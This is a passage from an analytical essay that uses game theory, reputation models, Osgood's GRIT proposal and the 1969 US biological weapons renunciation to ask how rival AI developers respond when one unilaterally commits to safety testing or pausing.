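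The penalty that makes A's refusal to skip tests believable can also stop A from retaliating. If customers and staff will punish A for skipping tests, they may do so even when B skipped first. A penalty of 2 would cut A's payoff from retaliating to 1, which is less than the 2 it gets by continuing to test alone. B could then skip tests without fear of retaliation, as it would against any unconditional refusal in the prisoner's dilemma. A could avoid this by announcing the exception in advance, and OpenAI has done something similar. According to 80,000 Hours, the company updated its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. The word "might" leaves rivals unsure what OpenAI would do, and critics could fairly read the clause as permission to lower its standards, but rivals can see from it that OpenAI's caution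 depends partly on theirs.

Some evidence suggests that people play this way without any formal commitment. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices on what their opponent had just done, and a handful of conditional strategies reproduced the pattern. Players who had fallen behind were also more inclined to take the unsafe option. If a first mover loses the lead by refusing, its rival therefore has less reason to cut corners, but the first mover will feel more pressure to abandon its refusal. It is unclear how closely laboratory players resemble the board of an AI company.

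### An accident that hurts everyone

The two tables leave out the possibility that one developer's untested product harms the other developer too. Suppose that an untested product exposes everyone to an accident with an expected cost of L, and that a second untested product adds nothing to the danger. B's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma become:

| | A tests | A skips |
|---|---|---|
| B tests | 6 | 2 − L |
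| B skips | 8 − L | 3 − L |

If A skips, B faces L whether or not it skips too, so B ignores L and skips, however large L is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a similar cancellation to explain the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). In its model, the winner gains a sizeable advantage, neither side can accept coming second, and both deploy early, as they would if there were no risk of catastrophe.

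If B believes A's refusal, the cancellation no longer holds. When A tests, whether the accident can happen depends on B alone, and B does better to test whenever L is greater than 2. With L equal to 3, the differences between B's payoffs are the same as in the assurance game. A rival that believes the refusal can no longer tell itself, as it could while both were racing, that its own caution would make no difference. This seems to me the best reason to hope that it will respond to the refusal.

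B's choice depends heavily on whether the dangers overlap. If each untested product brings a separate chance of an accident, two of them bring a loss of 2L, and B will test whatever A does if L is greater than 1. Some models make the danger private. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers that ignore safety procedures move faster and save money, but only they risk a setback that wipes out what they have earned. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that customers find out about the unsafe developer and refuse its product. Two teams share the market in proportion to their speed. Suppose the market is worth 10 per round, safety costs 1, and unsafe development is one and a half times as fast. Against a safe rival, B earns 5 − 1 = 4 by being safe and 6 by being unsafe, unless it is caught and earns nothing. It should be safe if the chance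 of being caught is above one third. A large prize at the end of the race would raise that threshold.

The size of the danger also matters when the race unfolds over time. According to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh modelled two firms that advance towards a rising safety threshold while sharing one risk of disaster. In their model, perpetual racing is possible when the risk is low but not when it is high. This conflicts with the claim that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference, and the difference probably depends on whether a firm that slows down can expect to change anything. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* itself traces racing to three causes: companies discount the future, ignore the part of the hazard that falls on others, and want to beat their rivals to the prize. A refusal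 by one rival directly weakens only the third cause.

### How careful can the leader afford to be?

Real companies can also test a bit less rather than not at all. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman allowed for this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), probably the best-known model of an AI race. Each team has some level of capability and chooses how much safety to give up for speed, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains, the model's other main factor, "enmity", measures how bad a team considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. At an enmity of 1 the two are equally bad, and at 0 the team doesn't mind who wins.

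Let a safe victory be worth 1, a disaster 0, and a rival's safe victory 1 minus the enmity. Take an enmity of 0.8 and a leader that is 0.2 ahead. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can let it win, which is worth 0.2s, or overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − 0.2. The runner-up does better by overtaking if s is greater than 0.25. So the leader can't be more than 25% safe without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake, and the chance of disaster is at least 75%.

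Now suppose the leader commits to full safety and the runner-up believes it. The runner-up overtakes, but it only has to set its safety level slightly below 0.8 to do so. The chance of disaster falls to about 20%. The leader loses the race and ends up with 0.16 instead of 0.25, while everybody else is much better off. The runner-up exploits the refusal but still holds back a great deal, because it no longer has to cut many corners to win.

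Adding a third team 0.1 behind the runner-up reverses this good result. Once the leader has committed to full safety, the contest is effectively between the other two, and the same calculation with a lead of 0.1 gives a maximum safety level of 12.5%. The chance of disaster is now at least 87.5%, which is worse than before the refusal. The percentages depend on the numbers I chose, but the effect of a refusal generally depends on how closely matched the remaining racers are.

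The model assumes a single race, settled in one move, in which more safety always means less speed. Surprisingly, danger rises in the model as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind knows how much safety to cut. Fudenberg and Koh, however, find that hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain a slower pace. The length of the race helps explain the difference. A team can use information to work out how to overtake its rival in a single race, but in a long one it can also use it to see that the rival has sped up, and respond.

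Another model, from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, sorts two-player races into four kinds. The New Indian Express describes them:

- In "Safe Harmony" both players pause.
- In "Preemption" both race.
- In "Trust" both would rather pause but fear that the other will take advantage.
- In "Subversion" the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up.

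A believable refusal is most useful in "Trust". It is unnecessary in "Safe Harmony" and changes nothing in "Preemption". In "Subversion", it gives the laggard the chance it wanted to sprint. The laggard stops sprinting if it comes to see catastrophe as worse than it had thought, but not if its supply of chips is cut off.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the pro-racing view as a prisoner's dilemma, then disputes the payoffs that push countries towards racing. It argues that supporters of racing overestimate the prize, underestimate the dangers, and overlook that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If that's right, a country might hold back out of self-interest, and others' refusals would matter less.

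### Emission cuts that others undo

Economists studying pollution have worked on a similar problem for longer. Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, asked what happens when one country cuts its emissions further than its own interest requires, perhaps to set an example. Without an agreement between countries, the others emit more, so total emissions fall by less than the original cut. If the countries later negotiate, total emissions may end up higher than if the country had not made the extra cut.

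In a simple example, two countries, A and B, each gain 12e − e²/2 from emitting e, and each suffers damage equal to half the square of total emissions. Without any agreement, both emit 4. If A cuts its emissions to 2, each additional tonne does B less harm than before, so B raises its own emissions from 4 to 5 and the total falls by only 1.

| | A emits | B emits | Total | A's payoff | B's payoff |
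|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| A commits to 2, still no agreement | 2 | 5 | 7 | −2.5 | 23 |
| Equal cuts by agreement | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |

The second row also shows how A's commitment damages the later negotiation. Before it, both countries would have agreed to equal cuts, which would have raised each country's payoff from 8 to 14.4. Once A has committed without getting anything in return, B gets 23 if the talks fail, so it rejects equal cuts. Even the best deal for A that B would now accept leaves A with about 4.9, less than the 8 it had when neither country was cutting.

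Other economists have qualified this. *International pollution problems* (Zagonari, 1998) notes that Hoel's framework is static. *Free trade and global warming* (Copeland and Taylor, 2005) splits a country's response to cuts elsewhere into free riding, the movement of polluting production across borders, and an income effect. The income effect can work against the other two, because richer countries may choose to pollute less. Brandt (2013) drops the assumption that everyone knows how harmful the pollution is, and reaches the opposite conclusion to Hoel. A credible unilateral cut then signals that the damage is high, so the other countries cut more and total emissions fall.

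Which of these applies to AI depends on why the rival would react. Hoel's offsetting occurs because the next unit of pollution does less harm when others pollute less. One company testing its model doesn't obviously make an accident from another company's untested model less likely, so there is less reason to expect a rival to cut more corners. It may still do so for commercial reasons, if the first mover's customers become available. The bargaining problem carries over more easily, because a company that has already stopped has little left to offer in negotiations over a joint slowdown.

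Brandt's argument also applies here, but only if the refusal reflects something the first mover knows. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Amodei said Anthropic's November 2026 delay was not caused by a safety incident or by any reasonable concern that one had occurred. That may have reassured the public, but it gave OpenAI and Google little reason to think their own models were more dangerous than they had supposed.

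### The quarrel over stopping alone

In autumn 2026 these questions came up in a public argument about whether AI companies should stop. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published "Against SURA", using an acronym he coined for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". His definition, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, covers the view that companies which take alignment seriously must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them, that their employees should quit, and that countries should unilaterally ban or heavily restrict AI progress.

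Alexander supports a mutual pause, which he calls Plan A, but doubts that it will happen. The fallback is Plan C, which the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik (2026) summarises in *Contra Scott on SURA*. Under this plan, the careful companies first widen their lead over the careless ones. As AI approaches a dangerous level, they pause together, use the lead to make one system safe, and release it just before the others catch up. A company that has already stopped can't do this because it has no lead to use. In the terms used here, Alexander thinks the lone tester's payoff is much lower than 2, because it includes losing any say in how the most powerful systems get built. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI pause will likely backfire* similarly complains that a lone halt favours the least responsible actors.

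In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Irving (2026) answers that Alexander argued against a weak version of the unilateral pause. In the version Irving defends, a company stops its frontier training runs, and perhaps its research into new capabilities, and moves the staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. It resumes training if the other companies keep going. Alexander had earlier mocked others for the same mistake in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, where a supporter keeps proposing a mutual pause and an exasperated opponent keeps objecting to a unilateral one.

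A limited pause is a conditional refusal in which the first mover holds back before its rival does. In the prisoner's dilemma, A loses 1 for each round it tests alone (2 instead of 3) and gains 3 for each round B joins it (6 instead of 3). If A tries this for one round and nine more remain, it gives up 1 for a chance to gain 27, so the trial is worthwhile if B is at least 4% likely to join. But A may lose more than that round's sales. If falling behind means A loses another 10 later, the chance has to be above 41%. The limited pause also avoids the worst of Hoel's bargaining problem, since B can't count on A holding back if the talks fail.

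Irving also argues that persuading a company to pause on condition that others do is not always easier than persuading it to pause alone. A company that pauses alone can define the pause to suit its own teams and training runs. A conditional promise commits it to acting on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, which companies tend not to do. This agrees with the view of Dafoe and colleagues that unconditional commitments are easier to make. Irving's own plan has a similar weakness, because deciding whether the pause has failed takes the same sort of evidence, though a fixed end date would help.

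Anthropic's measures of 30 November had some of the features Irving wanted. The company set its own terms, postponed its training run and introduced a 14-day wait before using any new frontier model to build the next ones. UNN notes that Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. But Anthropic did not make resuming depend on whether anyone else had paused, so rivals gained nothing by joining in.

Zvi agrees with Alexander that a global pause would be best but may well not happen, and that in many of the good outcomes somebody made Plan C work. Both consider this Alexander's strongest point. But Zvi objects that Alexander treats SURA as all or nothing. He accepts that Plan C would suffer if every careful company and employee stopped, but he thinks one more resignation or one more call to stop is different, and he expects the reasonable versions to help both plans. He also denies that there is a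 consensus in favour of SURA among the people Alexander was addressing. In his response to Amodei's second essay, Zvi reads Amodei as admitting that a company can still spread good practices from second place, which would suggest that a company that slows down can keep some influence.

These disagreements are about who follows, how much a lead is worth, and whether a company that has stopped can start again. The participants also disagree about how dangerous the technology is. In an exchange that Zvi reproduces, Alexander put the chance that a really good version of Plan C would work at over 90%, and the overall chance of doom at 25%. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect a solution to alignment within a lead of six to twelve months. Zvi considers a 90% chance of doom under Plan C plausible, though he isn't sure of it.

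The same difference underlies the analogies that Alexander and Pace use. In a reply to Vitalik, quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), Alexander said he would not ask Ukraine to surrender unilaterally, or any country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. Pace instead described a safety company that starts building a doomsday device because a rival is building one and its own staff are more upstanding. In Alexander's examples it is good, or at least bearable, if the better side wins, whereas Pace's device kills everyone no matter who finishes it. The two could therefore agree about how rivals respond to a refusal and still disagree about whether to make one.

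Vitalik objects that any company could convince itself that it is the good one and must therefore stay ahead, so the plan amounts to open jingoism. This is mainly a moral argument, but it also matters strategically, because if every company reasons this way, none will be the first to stop.

An example with invented numbers helps separate the strategic question from the question of how dangerous the race is. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a global pause if the careful company keeps racing, and that such a pause would turn out well 95% of the time. Without a global pause, an optimist puts the chance that things go well at 75%, and a pessimist puts it at 10%. Both think this chance would fall by 5 percentage points if the careful company stopped for good and the race went on, because the company would lose influence, but by only 1 point if it paused for a limited time. The table shows how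 likely a global pause would have to become to make stopping worthwhile.

| | Stopping for good | Limited pause |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 28% | 14% |
| Pessimist | 15% | 11% |

The optimist needs a stop to nearly triple the chance of a global pause, while the pessimist needs it to raise that chance by half. For a limited pause, their thresholds are almost the same. People who disagree about the danger may therefore disagree less than they think about a limited pause, provided the company can resume without having lost much. If a short pause makes the company lose its lead permanently, the thresholds in the first column apply instead.

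Governments face the same choice, with much longer delays at stake. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, he thinks the United States should resume as slowly as it can without losing. This resembles Irving's limited pause, with a country in place of a company. Lifland disagrees with Amodei largely about the danger, though. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, whereas Amodei seems to him to believe a domestic slowdown could be enough. On Lifland's view, the United States can't gain enough time by pausing alone, so it should pause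 mainly to influence China.

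## How long does the trust last?

If a rival responds to a company's refusal by holding back too, it faces the same decision again with its next product. By then it has seen whether that company kept its word. A kept promise is evidence of reliability, but the evidence is weaker the more likely an unreliable company would have been to keep the same promise.

Suppose a rival thinks the first mover is equally likely to be a reliable company, which never breaks its word, or an unreliable one, which keeps each promise 80% of the time. An unreliable company would keep three promises in a row with probability 0.8³, or about 0.51, so three kept promises raise the rival's confidence that the first mover is reliable from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.51), or about 66%. If the promises were easy to keep, an unreliable company might keep each one 95% of the time, and the same record would raise the rival's confidence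 only to 54%.

| Chance that an unreliable company keeps each promise | Rival's confidence after three kept promises | Kept promises needed for 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 54% | 43 |
| 80% | 66% | 10 |
| 30% | 97% | 2 |

A single breach cuts the rival's confidence to zero in every row, because a reliable company by definition never breaks its word. Allowing for honest mistakes changes this only a little. If a reliable company fails 1% of the time, one breach after three kept promises that an unreliable company would keep 80% of the time cuts the rival's confidence from about 66% to 9%.

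The rival also has to predict whether the company will keep its next promise, which may be much harder to keep than the last three. Suppose an unreliable company would keep the next one only 10% of the time. If the company has kept three promises, each of which an unreliable company would keep 80% of the time, the rival should put the chance that it keeps the next one at 70%. If an unreliable company would keep each of those three 95% of the time, the rival should put the chance at 58%. If the rival needs to be 60% sure before it will test, only the first record is good enough.

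### A careless company with a perfect record

The unreliable company in this example breaks its promises at random, but a shrewder one would choose when to break them. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, worked out when it would do so. They started from a puzzle about a chain store that faces one potential competitor after another. The store would like to scare competitors away by fighting the first few with price cuts. But fighting costs more than giving way, so the store will give way to the last competitor, when there is nobody left to scare. The last competitor knows this and enters whatever happened earlier, so the store has no reason to fight the second-last one either. The economist Reinhard Selten had shown that this reasoning extends back to the first competitor, which implies that the store never fights.

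Kreps and Wilson added a small chance that the store enjoys fighting. An ordinary store then gains by fighting early competitors, who can't tell which kind of store they face. In one example, a competitor gains ½ if the store gives way and loses ½ if it fights, and the store has a 10% chance of being the kind that enjoys fighting. No competitor enters until only three are left. Even if the chance is one in a thousand, competitors stay out while more than ten remain.

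Unlike the store, which wants others to fear it, a first mover wants rivals to trust it. Kreps and Wilson thought their analysis would also apply to other kinds of reputation, including those that hold a cartel together, and it adapts easily to the test-or-skip game. Suppose two developers, A and B, will each release ten products, with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. Each time, B decides first whether to test, and A has promised to test whenever B does. If B skips, A skips too. B thinks there is a 10% chance that A is careful and will always keep the promise.

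Once B has tested, a careless A gains 2 by breaking its word (8 instead of 6). But B will then never trust it again, and a careless A would rather save its breach for the end. The same method gives this pattern of play:

| Product | B's confidence that A is careful, if A has kept its word so far | What B does | What a careless A does if B tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 10% | Tests | Keeps its word |
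| 9 | 10% | Tests | Keeps its word one time in three |
| 10 | 25% | Tests 40% of the time | Breaks its word |

B tests the tenth product only if it is at least 25% sure that A is careful, because below that it expects less than the 3 it could get by skipping. Its confidence can rise from 10% to 25% only if most careless developers have already revealed themselves on the ninth product.

The first eight kept promises don't change B's opinion of A, because a careless A would have kept them too. B is still right to trust A on those products. So a rival can hold back for years in response to promises from a company it thinks is probably careless, and a long clean record doesn't show that the company will behave well when it no longer needs its reputation.

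A company has reason to keep its commitments if a single breach would ruin its reputation. Kreps and Wilson remark that a reputation seems to be more powerful the more fragile it is, so a company whose customers and rivals readily forgive lapses has less reason to avoid them. They also point out that a player may protect a reputation that nobody believes, as long as nobody is sure what the others believe. A company might therefore keep its word even if its closest competitor knows it is careless, because another competitor might not know.

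Reputation can also work against a first mover. Kreps and Wilson find that when each side is unsure how tough the other is, and both have a reputation to protect, the contest becomes a game of chicken in which each side accepts losses, hoping the other will give in. A rival that wants to be known for never slowing down might race at a loss for a while to see whether the first mover abandons its commitment.

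All of these predictions depend on what the players suspect about each other at the start. Kreps and Wilson themselves thought a theorist could probably get almost any result by choosing the right initial suspicions.

### If the next product may be the last

In the ten-product example, both developers know when the race will end. Real developers don't, so their choices depend on how likely they think another round is. A careless A that breaks its word today gains 2, while waiting gives it a chance to gain 5 on the next product (8 instead of 3), so it breaks its word at once if it thinks the chance of a next product is less than 40%. B expects this, and tests only if it is already at least 25% sure that A is careful. Similarly, the chain store gives way to the first competitor that enters if it cares too little about the future.

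If the first sufficiently powerful AI system wins its maker nearly everything, rivals will have little chance to punish a broken promise afterward. A developer that promises restraint while predicting that such a system is a year away therefore gives its rivals a reason to doubt the promise.

Rising stakes make matters worse. Suppose the tenth product is worth ten times as much as each of the others. A careless A then has much more to gain by reaching the tenth product with its reputation intact. If B were at all likely to test that product, every careless A would keep its word on the ninth, so B would learn nothing from the kept promise. In equilibrium, B's trust is weakest on the tenth product, which it tests only 4% of the time even after nine kept promises.

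People in laboratory experiments don't reason backwards this thoroughly. In repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a known final period, cooperation typically declines towards the end but doesn't vanish. The problem remains when the end is unknown. *Facing the Grim Truth* reports an experiment in which people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against robots. Some participants defected after cooperating, perhaps to make one last profitable move before the game stopped.

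### When rivals can't see clearly

Kreps and Wilson assume that everybody sees exactly what the store did. Outsiders rarely see a company's safety testing that clearly. They have to rely on published reports, leaks and the behaviour of the finished product, any of which can mislead.

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, studied a long-lived player who meets an endless series of opponents. Each opponent plays once and sees only noisy evidence of what the player has done. The player might be committed to a certain course of action, or might be an ordinary player who would like people to think so. They proved that opponents will almost certainly discover an ordinary player's pretence in the end, if that player would not follow the course of action once opponents knew it was ordinary.

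Suppose outside reports suggest a breach 10% of the time when a company is reliable and 20% of the time when it is not. One report of a breach then halves the odds that the company is reliable. A rival that was 66% confident in the company drops to 49%, but a rival that was 99% confident drops only to 98%. So the better a company's reputation, the less it loses from a breach. It breaches repeatedly, and the bad reports accumulate until nobody believes it. If rivals could observe its conduct perfectly, the first breach would expose it, and fear of that could keep it honest indefinitely.

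Reputation is still worth having in this model. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine had shown earlier that a patient player can do nearly as well, averaged from the start of the game, as if it were committed. Cripps and colleagues accept this and add that the benefit is temporary.

The trust may still last a long time. With the error rates above, a rival that starts at even odds needs an average of about 50 reports on an unreliable company to become 90% sure that the company is unreliable. If outsiders get two informative reports a year, that takes 25 years. The theorem therefore matters less for a race that might be over in five years, unless the reports are much more accurate than in this example.

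The assumptions behind the two results fit a technology race to different degrees.

| | Kreps and Wilson | Cripps and colleagues | AI race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Fixed and known | Endless | A few major products, with an unknown end |
| Stakes | The same each time | The same each time | Probably rising |
| What others see | Every move | Noisy signals | Noisy signals |
| Opponents | A series of competitors, or one that returns | A series of opponents who each play once | A few rivals that meet repeatedly |
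| Can a player's character change? | No | No | Yes |

The difference in opponents matters less than it seems to. In the basic chain-store game, Kreps and Wilson get the same result when a single competitor returns each time, and Cripps and colleagues give conditions under which their theorem still holds for a long-lived opponent. But opponents must be able to tell good conduct from bad after enough observations. If rivals can't learn anything from outside reports about how carefully a company tests, a careless company can keep its reputation forever.

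The theorem's assumption that players' characters are fixed is a bigger problem. A promise that a company kept three years ago may be weak evidence of what it will do under new leaders or owners. The possibility of such changes makes rivals less sure of any company, but it also prevents the complacency on which the theorem depends, because a company that can never fully convince its rivals always has something to gain by proving itself again. Cripps and colleagues suggest that reputations can last if something continually renews the doubt about a player's type, as happens in models where the type can change over time.

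### Small steps, announced in advance

These models describe what happens to a reputation that already exists. In the early 1960s, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for two hostile powers to build some trust in the first place. Under "graduated reciprocation in tension reduction", or GRIT, one side makes small conciliatory moves without waiting for an agreement and makes larger ones if the other side responds. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961) reports two of his suggestions. The United States could withdraw from some foreign bases, or make its early warning system work in both directions, to show that it did not intend to strike first.

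Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes the six rules that Osgood laid down in his 1962 book, *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. In brief, they are:

1. Take bigger risks only as the other side reciprocates.
2. Vary the steps, so that they include scientific, cultural and economic moves as well as disarmament.
3. Keep each step unpredictable until its announcement.
4. Be sincere, because both allies and enemies will soon notice a pretence.
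5. Announce each step publicly before carrying it out, present it as part of a deliberate policy, and invite the other side to respond in some form.
6. Continue for a considerable time, whether or not the other side reciprocates at once.

The updating example helps explain why this might work. An announcement tells the other side what to look for, so it can check whether the step happened. Larger steps are also better tests of reliability. If an unreliable side would carry out the first step 95% of the time, the second 80% and the third 50%, completing all three raises the other side's confidence from 50% to 72%. Three steps as easy as the first would raise it only to 54%.

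The sixth rule seems to invite the other side to accept each concession and give nothing back, but the first rule limits the damage. A developer that tests alone on products making up 5% of its business loses 0.05 per round instead of 1, which it can sustain for a long time. Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions* explains that Osgood wanted each step to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security. He later became more cautious. According to Bidgood, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a 1980 article by Osgood listed ten criteria and put much more emphasis on protecting the side that moves first.

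*Unilateral Initiatives*, an essay on the strategy, warns against steps so large that the other side cannot reciprocate. By that standard, a promise to let in outside evaluators is a better first step for an AI company than a permanent halt, because a rival can match the promise without giving up its business.

GRIT doesn't protect against a rival who cooperates until the stakes are high enough to make cheating worthwhile. Bidgood cites Wheeler's 2018 objection that nothing in the method ensures that the two sides will stay trustworthy when the stakes rise and opportunism becomes more tempting. Kreps and Wilson's reasoning supports this objection, because a careless player would complete every small step to reach the large one. Osgood hoped that insincerity would soon become apparent, but in the ten-product example it stays hidden until the ninth product.

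### The laboratory tests of GRIT

From the 1960s onwards, psychologists tested parts of Osgood's proposal on people playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas, usually against a simulated opponent with a programmed strategy. In *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, Lindskold and Collins (1978) had 32 groups and 32 individuals play 30 trials against one of four strategies. The GRIT strategy began with a general statement of intent, announced each choice in advance, and retaliated to some extent if the participants exploited it. Another strategy made deceptive announcements. A third was tit-for-tat, which copies the other side's last move. This design helps separate the effect of honest announcements from the effects of talk and of reciprocity.

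Another experiment looked at exploitation more directly, by putting 96 people against a simulated player that cooperated half the time for the first ten trials. For the next ten, the simulated player either continued as before or switched to GRIT, again with some retaliation. Participants chose before it, at the same time or afterwards. Those who chose afterwards could take advantage of a cooperative move without any risk in that round, like a rival that hears a refusal before deciding whether to test. The experimenters predicted that GRIT would produce more cooperation even among these participants, and the results broadly supported the prediction.

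*Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary* (Patchen, 1987) reviewed experiments, computer simulations and studies of relations between countries. In both the laboratory and international studies, a policy of general reciprocity usually won an adversary's cooperation if it included unilateral initiatives to break out of mutual competition. This resembles the limited pause that Irving defends.

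It is less clear which parts of the strategy make it effective. In a later experiment, 120 people played a version of the game with six choices instead of two, and GRIT combined with tit-for-tat did no better than GRIT alone. Even Common Dreams' *Escalation or Reconciliation* (2022), which proposes GRIT as an alternative to escalation in Ukraine and elsewhere, claims only that a controlled laboratory test affirmed "some efficacy" for it.

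The GRIT player retaliated in both experiments that compared it with other strategies, so those experiments provide little support for a company promising to hold back whatever its rivals do. They are better evidence for holding back unconditionally at first, then responding to what rivals do.

### From thirty trials to an AI company

Students playing for small sums differ from companies in ways that mostly make trust easier. A participant who cooperates and gets exploited loses a little money, while a company could lose its market. Participants also see the payoffs and exactly what the other player chose, and they get many chances to learn. A company that releases two major products a year would need five years to keep the ten promises that brought a rival's confidence to 90% in the second row of the first table, and by then it may have new leaders.

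Companies also make decisions in groups. In one set of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, two-person teams at first cooperated significantly less than individuals, and their recorded discussions showed that they were afraid of being the only side to cooperate. In another set, where random errors sometimes reversed a player's choice, groups and individuals cooperated at similar rates. The groups were more forgiving, but the most common strategy for both was to defect every time. If a company's board resembles the two-person teams, the fear of being the only one to hold back will strongly influence its first response to a refusal.

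Companies have some advantages over the participants in building trust. Their executives know each other, hire from the same pool of researchers and expect to deal with one another for years, whereas the participants faced a program for one session. Companies also share the risk of an accident, which an ordinary prisoner's dilemma leaves out. The experiments are therefore a reasonable guide to which behaviour encourages trust, such as honest announcements and limited retaliation, but a poor guide to how much trust a company would gain by copying it.

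## What happened when states held back first?

Memoirs and declassified papers now show how some governments interpreted a rival's unilateral commitment to limit its weapons programs. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026) compares three such commitments by the United States or the Soviet Union, on biological weapons in 1969, nuclear tests in 1985, and short-range nuclear weapons in 1991.

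### Biological weapons, 1969

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, including those meant to incapacitate rather than kill, and would limit its research to defences such as vaccines. He added toxins (poisons produced by living things or in a laboratory) some months later, according to Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*. He kept the country's chemical weapons but promised not to use them first.

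Nixon ended a substantial programme. Tucker and Mahan (2009), in *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*, describe a complex that included a laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland and an open-air test site at Dugway Proving Ground. Trials on land and at sea had convinced the army that it could carry out a large-scale biological attack. But Nixon's science advisers reported that the weapons were slow, unpredictable and unreliable in the field, and that they kept badly in storage. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. According to the National Security Archive, the government also wanted to answer public criticism of its germ warfare programme, which the Vietnam War had intensified. Because Nixon gave up little that he valued, his decision gave a Soviet analyst little evidence of whether he would give up something he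 did value.

The Americans tried to show that they had kept their word. They destroyed their biological weapons stocks in front of American and foreign reporters, and in August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former weapons buildings that were becoming cancer laboratories. Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016). A tour could show that work had stopped in those buildings, but it could not rule out that the work had moved elsewhere.

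In public, the Soviet Union responded well. Its diplomats had insisted on a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons, but in August 1970, nine months after Nixon's announcement, American diplomats noticed signs that this position was shifting. A year later the two governments published identical drafts of a treaty on biological weapons alone. Countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. It banned a whole class of weapons but set up no inspections.

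The Soviet Union secretly did the opposite. It had run a biological weapons programme since about 1928, and sometime between 1969 and 1971 its leaders decided to build a much larger one that would use genetic engineering. A top-secret edict of 1971 created Biopreparat, the programme's civilian arm. Zilinskas calls the expanded programme by far the largest and most sophisticated of its kind in the world. It broke international law for about 20 years, until Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, ordered it to stop and admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

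### What did the Soviet side believe?

Soviet officials held different beliefs about Nixon's renunciation. Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg interviewed scientists from the secret laboratories, who all recalled compulsory briefings by the KGB, the Soviet security service. The briefers told them that the United States was still developing germ weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. They usually said that the Americans had closed their government laboratories but passed the work to universities and private companies. Some of the scientists thought this was crude propaganda. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services must have known the story was false, because they saw the raw reports, but that people below them often did not. The director of a Moscow research institute later said that the Soviet military would not have believed the Americans whatever they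 did to prove it.

Two influential men had reasons to encourage this disbelief. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money for modern genetics. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko and banned the teaching of standard genetics. Ovchinnikov reportedly said that the party would pay nothing for ten new medicines but would give full support to one weapon. General Yefim Smirnov ran the weapons programme and had to defend it against colleagues who thought that a nuclear power did not need biological weapons. Nixon's decision seemed to prove those colleagues right, so Smirnov had reason to call it a fraud. Much of this is Zilinskas's reconstruction, since the Soviet documents remain secret. If he is right, the renunciation's Soviet opponents had a motive to discredit it because it would have helped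 the advocates of restraint.

American intelligence made Smirnov's argument easier to make. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research, according to Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. One source, a Soviet military intelligence general named Dmitri Polyakov who secretly worked for the Americans, told Moscow that the United States had a hidden programme despite Nixon's announcement. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asks whether the deceivers were "a little too clever". Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes a harsher judgment from Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who call the campaign "a horrendous mistake", which may have reinforced what the Soviets already believed. Reinforcement seems a fair description of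 its effect, since the Soviet programme was four decades old and both Ovchinnikov and Smirnov had their own reasons to expand it.

Even if Soviet leaders had believed Nixon, they might well not have stopped. Zilinskas stresses the Soviet military's habit of copying American technology, and believing Nixon's renunciation would have removed that motive. But it would also have given them a chance at a monopoly, which is the temptation in the prisoner's dilemma.

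### Nuclear tests, 1985 to 1987

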